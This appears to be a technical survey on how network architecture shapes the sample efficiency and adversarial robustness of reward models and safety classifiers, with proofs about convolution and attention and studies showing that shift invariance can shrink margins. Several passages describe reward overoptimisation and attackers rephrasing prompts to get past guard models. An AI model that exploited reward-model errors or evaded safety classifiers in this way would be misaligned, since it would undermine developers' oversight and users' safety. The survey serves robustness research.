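# How network architecture affects the robustness of reward models and safety classifiers

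## Reward models, safety classifiers and the assumptions built into a network

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, and developers use its scores to train the language model. A safety classifier, also known as a guard model, labels prompts, responses or images as safe or unsafe so that a service can block the unsafe ones. Both learn from examples, and a small change to the input, such as a misspelt word, an extra pair of quotation marks or a few altered pixels, can change the output of either. A network's architecture (how its units connect and which of them share parameters) affects what it learns from a given set of examples. A better-chosen architecture might make reward models and safety classifiers harder to mislead, but much of the evidence on this comes from other networks, mainly image classifiers and programs that play the board game Go.

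### How the two models reach a verdict

Reward models usually begin as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into lists of numbers, called the hidden representation, from which it normally predicts the next token. To turn it into a reward model, developers often add a small linear layer that computes one number from the final hidden representation, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this design an explicit reward model and writes the score of a response y to a prompt x as r(x,y) = ⟨u,h⟩, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden representation h with learned weights u. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probability that a language model gives the response.

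The training data are pairs. For each prompt, a human annotator (or a model standing in for one) has preferred a response y+ to another response y−. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, sets the probability of that choice at σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become probable, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

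−ln σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−))

If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give a loss of about 0.20. Researchers commonly evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting half.

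A safety classifier can work similarly, but it compares its score with a fixed threshold instead of with another response. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, though they add delay and computation. An activation probe needs less computation because it is a small classifier that takes as input the hidden representations the serving model has already computed. Standalone guards use only the text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested four public ones: an Aegis model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, MD-Judge from Mistral-7B, ShieldGemma-2 from Gemma-2, and Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B. All four are built on transformer language models, which is a large part of why evidence about the effects of architecture has to come from elsewhere.

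### Why an error costs more here

An ordinary test error rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty. A spam filter that misclassifies 1% of such messages will misclassify about 1% of its users' messages. The error rate of a reward model or safety classifier can be higher in use than in testing, because training a model against a reward model favors outputs that the reward model overrates, and attackers search for inputs that a safety classifier misclassifies.

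In the case of a reward model, the searcher is an optimisation procedure. Training raises the probability of whatever responses score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the result with a stand-in for human judgement. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth (the "gold" reward) and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model, the policy, against the proxies. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point, the gold reward under best-of-n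 followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to the data. The gold reward climbs at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it started at d = α/β. The proxy score keeps rising well after the peak. The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a written marking scheme: in one medical run that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score went on to 72%.

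An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. The damage comes from errors that correlate with what optimisation favours.

More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. The paper tests the dependence on M with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, taking M from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data multiplies √log M by only 1.4. (For the smallest proxies, a plain log M fitted about as well, which would still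 be slow.) The theory does not address architecture because it treats the reward of each response as an independent random draw, so a comparison between two responses carries no information about a third. Real responses resemble one another, and a network that generalises from the relevant similarities could learn more from each comparison.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If this also held across architectures, changing the architecture could improve robustness only by lowering that loss. However, all their reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture, so the experiment could not test this.

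With safety classifiers, people are the ones searching for errors. Someone who wants a blocked answer can keep rephrasing the request and share any wording that gets through. One success is enough, however accurately the classifier handles everyone else's messages.

### Inductive bias on a signal of eight numbers

Any finite set of examples is compatible with many functions that differ elsewhere. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of these functions to others. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025), following the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, defines it more precisely as the smallest set of assumptions that, together with the training data and a new input, lets one deduce the learner's prediction for that input. If we fit a straight line through scattered points, for example, the assumption of straightness determines every value between them.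 Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, note that such biases often make a model less flexible but able to learn from less data, and that a badly matched bias leads to worse solutions. Training procedures also carry biases, but those discussed here come mainly from the architecture.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights along its input. With the input (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the filter (1, 2, 1), the layer multiplies the first three inputs by the corresponding weights and adds the products: 0·1 + 0·2 + 2·1 = 2. It then moves the filter one place to the right and repeats the calculation. The six positions give the outputs (2, 5, 4, 1, 0, 0). This example contains four of the ideas that the rest depends on.

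Each output depends on only three neighbouring inputs (its receptive field), a property called locality. The same three weights are used at all six positions, which is called weight sharing. If the signal moves one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the outputs become (0, 2, 5, 4, 1, 0), which is the old pattern moved one place to the right. This is equivariance, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. In symbols, a function φ is equivariant if φ(g·x) = g·φ(x) for every transformation g in some set, here the shifts. The average of the six outputs is 12/6 = 2 for both signals, so it is invariant, meaning that the shift doesn't change it.

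The symmetry fails at the edge of the signal. If the original signal moves three places, to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0), the outputs are (0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 4). The final 1 of the earlier output has dropped off the end, so the average falls to 1.83. Behboodi and Cesa (2024) make the same point about real convolutional networks in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*. These networks are only approximately equivariant to shifts because images have borders.

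A fully connected layer, by contrast, gives every output its own weight for every input. A locally connected layer falls between the two, keeping the three-input windows but learning separate weights for each window. The weight counts below leave out the constant terms that real layers add.

| Layer | Each output depends on | Weights, 8 inputs to 6 outputs | Weights, 1,000 inputs to 998 outputs |
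|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all inputs | 48 | 998,000 |
| Locally connected | 3 neighbours, separate weights | 18 | 2,994 |
| Convolutional | 3 neighbours, shared weights | 3 | 3 |

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) explains that a fully connected layer can compute anything the other two designs can, by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest equal. Convolution therefore only restricts which functions a network can compute, which helps when the excluded functions were wrong anyway. A galaxy's type doesn't depend on where it appears in a photograph, so averaging over positions loses little. But moving the word "not" in a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a model that averaged over positions would miss the change.

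### What a transformer keeps

A transformer alternates two operations. One processes each token separately with the same weights at every position, so it keeps weight sharing. The other, self-attention, computes each position's new value as a weighted mixture of values from across the input, with weights that depend on the content. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby tokens, so locality is lost. A change to one token can alter every position that draws on it, whereas a change to one input in the filter example could reach at most three outputs. In most language models, positions draw only on earlier tokens, which is one reason to take the reward score from the end of the text. Plain attention also takes no account of order, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers break that symmetry by adding information about position.

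The vision transformer applies this design to images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and treated each patch as a token. Every layer of a convolutional network is local and shift-equivariant. In the vision transformer, only the patch-cutting and the operations on single patches have these properties, and the model must learn the patches' relative positions from data. It scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size after training on about 1.3 million images, but matched or outperformed them with 14 to 300 million.

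Even the patches may be unnecessary. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) made every pixel its own token and had the model learn all positions from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a small model of this kind reached 86.4% accuracy, against 83.7% with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The pixel version processes four times as many tokens, so its higher accuracy may partly reflect the far greater computation. Still, the result shows that high accuracy is possible without built-in locality. The model kept weight sharing, and the researchers report that removing both locality and weight sharing is not yet feasible. They measured accuracy on ordinary images, so the results don't show how the networks respond to a deliberately altered pixel.

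### Terms for change, data and safety of a verdict

A *small local change* is an edit to a few characters, words or pixels, or to one image patch, that should not alter the correct verdict. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with such edits, such as typing "pcean" for "ocean", and mainly checks whether the ranking of two responses stays the same. Inserting "not" is also a short edit, but it doesn't count because it changes the correct verdict.

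The *margin* is how much the scores must change to reverse a model's decision. It is the difference between two scores for a reward model and the distance between the score and the threshold for a safety classifier. Multiplying all scores and the threshold by ten makes every margin ten times larger without making the model harder to fool, so a margin means little without knowing how much a given change in the input can change the scores.

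That speed is the function's *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. In the filter example, raising one input by 1 raises the averaged output by at most 4/6, so the constant is 2/3 if we measure a change by adding up the absolute changes to the inputs. Suppose a classifier flags signals that average above 1.5. The first signal averaged 2, a margin of 0.5, so no change totalling less than 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75 can unflag it. This is the simplest form of a certificate, a proof of stability for one input.

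*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A suitable inductive bias lowers it by ruling out wrong candidate functions before training. This could matter a lot for reward models, because human comparisons are expensive.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Reward models are unusual because the policy trained on their scores produces the new inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers won more often in the training pairs, optimisation can push answers to lengths for which the data offer little guidance.

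### Average accuracy and the worst case

Accuracy under distribution shift is an average, the fraction of correct verdicts on inputs from a new source, such as photographs taken in fog or prompts full of typing errors. Worst-case robustness is stricter, because an input counts as a success only if the verdict stays correct under every change in a stated set. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to cause a wrong verdict.

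Accuracy under random edits can be very different from worst-case accuracy. If every input to a classifier has 1,000 permissible edits and exactly one of them flips the verdict, the classifier's accuracy is 99.9% under a random edit and zero in the worst case. A person trying edits at random would have about a 63% chance of finding the one that works within 1,000 attempts, and a person with some idea of where to look would need far fewer. Optimisation against a reward model finds errors more effectively than random edits but less effectively than an attacker, and it gets closer to the attacker as the search gets longer. A model's exploitability is what an optimiser or attacker can gain from its errors.

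An architecture can improve robustness to natural variation but reduce robustness to attack. Averaging over positions lets the small filter recognise its pattern in places where no training example had it, which helps under distribution shift. It also lets an attacker who learns which pattern raises the score put that pattern anywhere away from the edges and get the same increase. A good result on natural variation is therefore no substitute for a test against an attacker. The edits of Wu and colleagues are closer to a test of average-case robustness, because they were designed without reference to any particular model. Wu and colleagues expect edits tailored to one model to do more damage.

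### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Mathematical proofs can establish how many examples one class of network needs compared with another, and can separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, which is hard to do experimentally. But they hold for simplified networks and data with an assumed structure. Controlled comparisons train networks that differ in one design choice and keep the data and training the same. They are the best way to attribute a difference to architecture, but most of them use images, for which shifts are a more natural symmetry than they are for text.

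Guarantees against small changes cover the worst case for a given input and set of changes, but not changes outside that set. Audits of released reward models and safety classifiers test the systems people actually use, but these differ in data, size and training at once, so an audit can expose a weakness without tracing it to the architecture. Trained adversaries, studied most thoroughly in Go, give a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since it may have failed only because the search ended too soon.

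## Proofs about how many training examples are needed

Several proofs show that a network's architecture can change the number of training examples it needs by a large factor. One compares fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on a single task, which separates the reduction due to locality from the reduction due to weight sharing.

### A signal that can appear in any patch

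*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) introduces a classification task in which, as in real photographs, a small pattern determines the label and can be anywhere in the image. Each artificial image consists of k patches of d numbers each. The pattern, or signal, is a unit vector w* that the learner doesn't know. To make an example, we pick one patch at random, toss a coin for the label y (+1 or −1), put y·w* in the chosen patch, and add random noise of variance σ² to every number in the image. The learner must predict the labels of new images made in the same way.

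Each of the three networks has k hidden units and adds up their outputs. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is small, which helps suppress patches that contain only noise. In the locally connected and convolutional networks, each unit takes in one patch. The table shows how many examples each network needs to bring its error below a fixed level, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

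| Network | Weights | Examples needed | With k = 16, d = 64, leaving out σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least σ²k²d | at least 16,384 |
| Locally connected | kd | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | d | at most σ²(k + d) | at most 80 |

The locally connected network differs from the fully connected one only in locality and from the convolutional one only in weight sharing, so comparing the three shows the effect of each property separately. In the example, each property reduces the number of training examples needed at least 12.8-fold (16,384/1,280 and 1,024/80). When patches are large compared with their number, each reduction is close to a factor of k.

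The last column shows how the requirements scale and isn't a count of images. Three of the four theorems behind the table assume that σ is at most about 1/√k, so σ² would be at most about 1/16 here. The constants can also be large. In its full form, the upper bound for the locally connected network is at least 80k ln(kd), or about 8,900 in this example. The theorems describe what happens as k and d grow, and don't guarantee a gap at k = 16 and d = 64.

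### Why a learner with no preferred directions needs more

A fully connected network can compute everything the convolutional one can, and a training procedure could force it to use convolutional weights, in which case it would need no more examples. Any proof that it needs more therefore has to restrict the training procedure. Lahoti and colleagues consider only procedures that have no preferred directions in the input space, such as gradient descent from random Gaussian weights.

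Suppose we treat each training image as a single vector of kd numbers and apply the same rotation to all of them, which scrambles each image by mixing numbers from all its patches. If we also rotate the network's initial weights, all the weighted sums stay the same, so the errors are the same and every training update is a rotated copy of the original. After training, the rotated network gives each scrambled image the same output that the original network gives the unscrambled one. Rotating random Gaussian weights doesn't change their distribution, so on average the network learns from scrambled images as well as from ordinary ones. The network therefore gets no benefit from the division into patches.

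In scrambled images, the k possible placements of the signal are perpendicular directions with nothing else in common. Finding 15 of 16 directions shows only that the last is perpendicular to them. Each image contains the signal in one placement, so m images provide about m/k examples of each placement. Finding one direction among kd dimensions takes on the order of σ²kd examples. Setting m/k equal to σ²kd gives m = σ²k²d, the bound in the table.

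A locally connected network has the patch boundaries built in, so the same argument permits scrambling only within each patch. The learner looks for each direction among d dimensions, and m/k = σ²d gives m = σ²kd. It has to find the signal separately in each patch because the architecture doesn't link the weights of different patches. In the convolutional network, every image helps to train the same d weights. Lahoti and colleagues prove the convolutional network's upper bound using two steps of gradient descent. The first step turns the weights slightly towards the signal, which is enough for the threshold to filter out patches of pure noise, and the second recovers the signal from what remains. We might expect this to take about σ²d examples, and the researchers attribute the additional k in their bound to their analysis of gradient descent.

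### An advantage that more data cannot remove

Locality can also reduce the computation needed for learning. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies strings of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label depends on k consecutive bits, at a position that is the same in every example but unknown to the learner. If k is about log n, gradient descent can train a convolutional network to learn any such pattern, with a network size and a number of steps that grow only polynomially with n. A fully connected network of polynomial size can fail to learn these patterns.

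The hard case is parity, in which the label is the product of the k bits, so flipping any one of them flips the label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, starts out tiny because a fully connected network with random initial weights treats all sets of k bits alike and there are so many sets. For the output weights, the gradient's expected squared size is at most c²q divided by the number of sets, where q is the number of hidden units and c is the largest output a unit can have. With n = 1,024 and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10²³ sets. A network with a million hidden units and c = 1 would start with an expected squared gradient of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so training would make almost no progress. More examples would not enlarge this gradient, because it is an average over all possible inputs.

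Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that a locally connected network learns these patterns as well as a convolutional one. Weight sharing doesn't help because the pattern never moves. In the patch task the pattern does move, and sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about k. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the earlier argument shows the gradient is too small for a computer with finite precision, but doesn't give a lower bound on the number of examples.

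Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found that convolutional networks were more accurate than fully connected ones whatever the number of weights. They tested networks of two, four and six layers and various widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. So having fewer weights does not by itself explain why convolutional networks learn faster in the table, and a smaller fully connected network is no substitute for a local one.

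### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Behboodi and Cesa take a different approach, in which the size of the weights matters and their number does not. They consider a network with one convolutional layer, followed by averaging over positions and a linear output layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

test error ≤ training error + 2bM₁M₂/√m + 4√(2 ln(4/δ)/m)

where m is the number of training examples and b is the greatest length an input vector can have. M₁ and M₂ are limits on the lengths of the output weights and the filter weights. The filter (1, 2, 1), for example, has length √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.45. With b = M₁ = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms are about 0.05 and 0.12. Neither term depends on the number of inputs, so the bound is the same for a signal of eight numbers and a signal of a million, as long as neither is longer than b.

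Local filters tighten the bound. If there are N positions and each input belongs to at most s of the filter's windows, the term containing the weights is multiplied by √(s/N). For three-input windows, the factor is √(3/8), or about 0.61, on a ring of eight inputs and about 0.05 on a ring of 1,000.

The bound for convolution also holds for some networks that share weights without being equivariant. Suppose every output uses the same list of weights but matches them to the inputs in its own arbitrary order. Shifting the input then no longer shifts the output, yet Behboodi and Cesa's bound stays the same. (More generally, the vectors that assign the shared weights to the inputs must be perpendicular to one another and have length 1.)

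The bound limits how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. A network with arbitrary weight sharing could satisfy it by doing badly on both, so the bound doesn't show that arbitrary sharing is as useful as convolution. The bound also assumes nothing about symmetry in the data, so it doesn't account for the further advantage equivariance has when the data have the matching symmetry.

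### When the bias doesn't fit the task

Behboodi and Cesa's experiments show that too tight a restriction can lower test accuracy. They trained networks to tell five of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and varied the highest frequency the filters could use. Filters limited to low frequencies, which can vary only gradually, gave a smaller gap between training and test error but lower test accuracy, because the networks fitted the data less well. Allowing higher frequencies improved test accuracy up to a point, after which it mostly widened the gap. The networks with high-frequency filters also gained the most from additional data. Restricting a filter's frequencies also conflicts with restricting its positions, because the uncertainty principle means that a filter confined to a few frequencies has to spread over many positions.

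Weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about k when the signal w* means the same thing in every patch, but it makes the task impossible to learn if w* means +1 in the first half of the patches and −1 in the second half. The convolutional network applies the same function to every patch and adds up the results, so it can't use the signal's position, and its accuracy stays at 50% however many examples it gets. The locally connected network learns separate weights for each patch, so it can learn w* in some patches and −w* in others from the same number of examples as in the original task.

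Both situations occur in text. A threat in the middle of a long message is usually still a threat if moved to the end, so a safety classifier benefits from applying what it learns at one position to all others. But context can matter, as when a quoted threat follows an explicit condemnation.

### What attention makes easier to learn

Transformers can handle such cases because attention connects distant tokens. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) proved that attention can also reduce the number of training examples needed. In their task, the input is a sequence of N tokens, each containing d numbers. The correct output at each position depends on only q of these tokens, and the input specifies which ones. Because the relevant tokens change between inputs, a network can't solve the task by learning a fixed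 set of positions.

A transformer with a single layer can learn this task from a number of examples that hardly depends on N, if it has at least q attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). A fully connected network needs a number of examples at least proportional to Nd. A recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another, needs a number that grows at least as fast as some power of N. In experiments with q = 1, the fully connected and recurrent networks needed many more examples as the sequences got longer.

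Here too, the architecture suits the task. With fewer than q heads, the same transformer can't learn the task, however many examples it is trained on. The proof also assumes the transformer is given position codes that make the relevant tokens easy to match. The researchers expect that the earlier layers of a real transformer would learn codes like these, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

The task partly resembles a reward model's work, since the quality of an answer can depend on a few words in a long prompt, such as a request to avoid an ingredient. But reward models have many layers, and the theory is much weaker for deep networks. According to *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), one earlier bound for transformers doesn't depend on sequence length but grows exponentially with depth. Behboodi and Cesa extend their bound to networks with several layers, but warn that bounds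 based on weight sizes generally track the actual error of deep networks poorly.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Some recent results address learning from preferences directly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a bound that, with high probability, has the following form:

share of pairs ranked correctly ≥ share of pairs with a true margin of at least t − cC/(t²λ)

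The true margin is the difference between the correct scores of two responses. The bound holds for any positive t, and c is a constant. C measures how flexible the set of possible scoring functions is, and includes a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. λ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. Poor connectivity makes λ small, which weakens the bound. For example, if annotators compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, no comparison would show how a poem should score relative to a recipe.

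Architecture affects this bound through C. The main part of C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions could fit random labels. Behboodi and Cesa bound the same kind of quantity, so locality or suitable weight sharing could in principle reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs. But the last term depends on the square of t, so making t about 3.2 times larger shrinks it as much as reducing C tenfold. If the pairs had clearer winners, we could choose a larger t without losing many pairs.

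Other papers also emphasise the margin. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives guarantees for deep reward models under a condition on how clear the preferences are. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses how choosing which sampled responses to compare changes both the margins and the connectivity. A developer can therefore improve the same bounds by choosing better pairs, without changing the network.

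Pretraining further weakens the case for a special architecture. The underlying language model has already learned from a large amount of text, which may provide the inductive bias that seems valuable when the preference dataset is small. A reward model may therefore need few comparisons even if its architecture provides little bias. The lower bounds for fully connected networks don't rule this out, because they assume initial weights with no preferred directions, and pretrained weights don't satisfy this assumption.

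In the most favourable case, a reward model could need very few comparisons. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are a weighted sum of p known features of an agent's behaviour. If the comparisons also record how strongly one behaviour is preferred, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples can be enough to determine the reward. An explicit reward model has the same form if we keep its language model fixed and train only the linear layer. If the hidden representation has 4,096 numbers, comparisons among 4,097 well-chosen responses could then be enough. Real datasets need significantly more, according to the paper, because we generally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which comparisons to choose. Ordinary preference data also usually record only which response won. The calculation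 also assumes that the pretrained representation contains the right features, which only experiments can check.

### Matched tasks and unaltered test examples

In these proofs, the favoured architecture needs far fewer training examples because the tasks were designed to suit it. The signal in the patch task means the same thing in every patch, and the label in the bit-string task depends on neighbouring bits. The proofs show how much a correct assumption can reduce the number of examples needed, but not whether the assumption is correct for human preferences or harmful text. Reward models learn a lot before they are trained on comparisons, so a new architecture probably reduces the number of examples they need by less than it would for networks that start from random weights.

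The proofs also measure error only on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about adversarial changes. In the patch task, all three networks can represent the same solution. The convolutional network stores w* once, the locally connected network stores a copy for each patch, and the fully connected network stores the same copies with zeros everywhere else. With these weights and the same threshold, the three networks give the same output for every image, including any image an attacker has altered. The convolutional network needs fewer examples to get close to this solution, but the solution is no harder to fool in that network than in the other two.

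An attacker could, for example, add a slightly stronger copy of the opposite signal to a patch that contains only noise. This would flip the sign of the total and change the label that all three networks assign. Every image in the task contains exactly one signal, so a network could have a very low test error and still be vulnerable to this attack.

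## Theory and tests of how convolution can make a classifier easier to fool

All three networks in the patch task can represent the same solution, but training doesn't necessarily lead them to it. Singla, Ge and colleagues proved in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that shift invariance leads to a much smaller margin in some simple cases, and they found signs of the same effect in networks trained on real images.

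### Shift invariance in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers in its input by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose it must give every shifted copy of an example the same label. The shifts are circular, so numbers that leave one end of the input re-enter at the other and there are no edge effects.

Singla and colleagues' theorem states that such a classifier can separate two classes only by their mean, which for images is the mean brightness. Every example of one class has to be brighter on average than every example of the other. If we write

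f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d

then the largest possible margin is the lowest f in the brighter class minus the highest f in the darker class. The margin here is the width of the gap between the classes, measured as a distance between inputs.

The proof averages the classifier's sum over all d shifts of an input x, for any list of weights w whose squares add up to 1. Across the shifts, each weight multiplies each number in x exactly once, so the average is f(w)·f(x). For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the average gap between the sums for their shifted copies is therefore f(w)·(f(x₂) − f(x₁)), and the smallest gap can't be larger than the average. Since f(w) is at most 1, the margin is at most f(x₂) − f(x₁). Equal weights of 1/√d achieve this maximum because shifting the input then doesn't change the sum.

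### A white dot and a black dot

Singla and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two images. One has a single white pixel (value 1) on a gray background (value 0), and the other has a black pixel (value −1) in the same place. Without shift invariance, the best linear classifier uses only that pixel, where the images differ by 2, so the margin is 2. With shift invariance, the classifier can use only f, which is 1/√d for the image with the white pixel and −1/√d for the other. The margin falls to 2/√d, which is 2/28, or about 0.071, for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

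The boundary lies halfway between the classes, so an attacker has to cross half the margin. Without shift invariance, this takes a change of length 1, which erases the dot and leaves a plain gray image. With invariance, the attacker can darken every pixel by 1/784. This brings the sum of the pixels to zero, and any further darkening changes the classification, although the image still clearly shows a white dot. The change has a length of only 1/28, or about 0.036, and would be smaller in larger images. Singla and colleagues trained real networks on the two images and found similar distances: about 1 for a fully connected network and about 1/√d for a shift-invariant convolutional one, where d is the number of pixels.

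Shift invariance alone doesn't force the margin to be this small. A rule that adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black dot, wherever they are. The smallest attack on the white dot lowers two pixels by 0.5 each, a change of length 0.71 for any image size. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both images, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart. A convolutional network could compute this rule by taking the largest value over all positions instead of the average. Most of the loss of margin therefore comes from the nearly linear boundary that training finds.

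### Why training finds a linear boundary

Singla and colleagues explain the linear boundary using results about infinitely wide networks. Under standard assumptions, gradient descent on such a network gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which classifies a new image by its similarity to each training image. The architecture determines the similarity measure. If the training set consists of one image and its negative, such as the two dots, the new image gets the label of the one it is more similar to.

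For a two-layer fully connected network, the difference between the two similarities is proportional to the dot product z·x of the new image z and the training image x, so the decision boundary is flat and as far as possible from both training images. A two-layer convolutional network that averages over positions compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other. Adding up these comparisons removes the information about position and leaves the total brightness of z times the total brightness of x. The convolutional network therefore classifies by mean brightness, even though its hidden units are nonlinear.

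The proof covers only two-layer networks and two training images that are negatives of each other. However, the networks in the dot experiment, which had finite width, behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts.

### Tests on trained networks

The 2021 experiments with real images used networks trained without any defence against attacks. Singla and colleagues searched for adversarial examples using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in a direction that raises the network's loss while keeping the total change within a limit. They also measured shift consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network gives the same label after a random shift.

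Their best-controlled experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position and the network is fully connected. Circular padding extends the image with pixels from its opposite edge, so the same filter can be applied at more positions. Shift consistency rose from 18% without padding to 30% with 16 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28, and the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. The filters weren't local and their size never changed, so the experiment suggests that sharing weights across positions reduced robustness. However, MNIST digits are centred, so shift invariance had little benefit in this test.

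On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones on unaltered images. They were more accurate under attack, especially when the attack was strong. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNets (deep convolutional networks) were much more accurate than fully connected networks on unaltered images but less accurate under strong attacks.

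The comparisons on other image sets point the same way:

| Images | Less shift-invariant networks (consistency) | More shift-invariant networks (consistency) | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35%), a sparse fully connected network (29%) | Five ResNets (over 75%) | AlexNet and the fully connected network lost accuracy more slowly |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) | AlexNet was the most robust |
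| ImageNet, with pretraining on a larger set | Two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | Two ResNets (87% and 88%) | The transformers were more robust |

These networks differ in much more than shift invariance. AlexNet, for example, is an early convolutional network that ends in large fully connected layers. Singla and colleagues considered one other explanation, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. VGG networks without it were still less robust than AlexNet. But on ImageNet the differences in consistency are small, and the table can't show that they caused the differences in robustness. In the smaller experiments, the attack took only ten steps from a single random start, so a longer search might have found more errors.

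No direct retest on the networks of 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports a result that doesn't fit the pattern, in which building in other symmetries, rotation and scale equivariance, improved robustness. Fully connected networks can also be fooled. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth, and cites an earlier proof for fully connected networks whose layers get narrower.

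### When invariance costs margin

Singla and colleagues also constructed data on which the convolutional network was more robust. Each input had 2,000 numbers, and each class was built from n perpendicular vectors. In one dataset, these vectors pointed in random directions. In the other, they were sine and cosine waves, with an odd number of cycles in one class and an even number in the other. The table gives the average length of the change needed to fool each network.

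| Data and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

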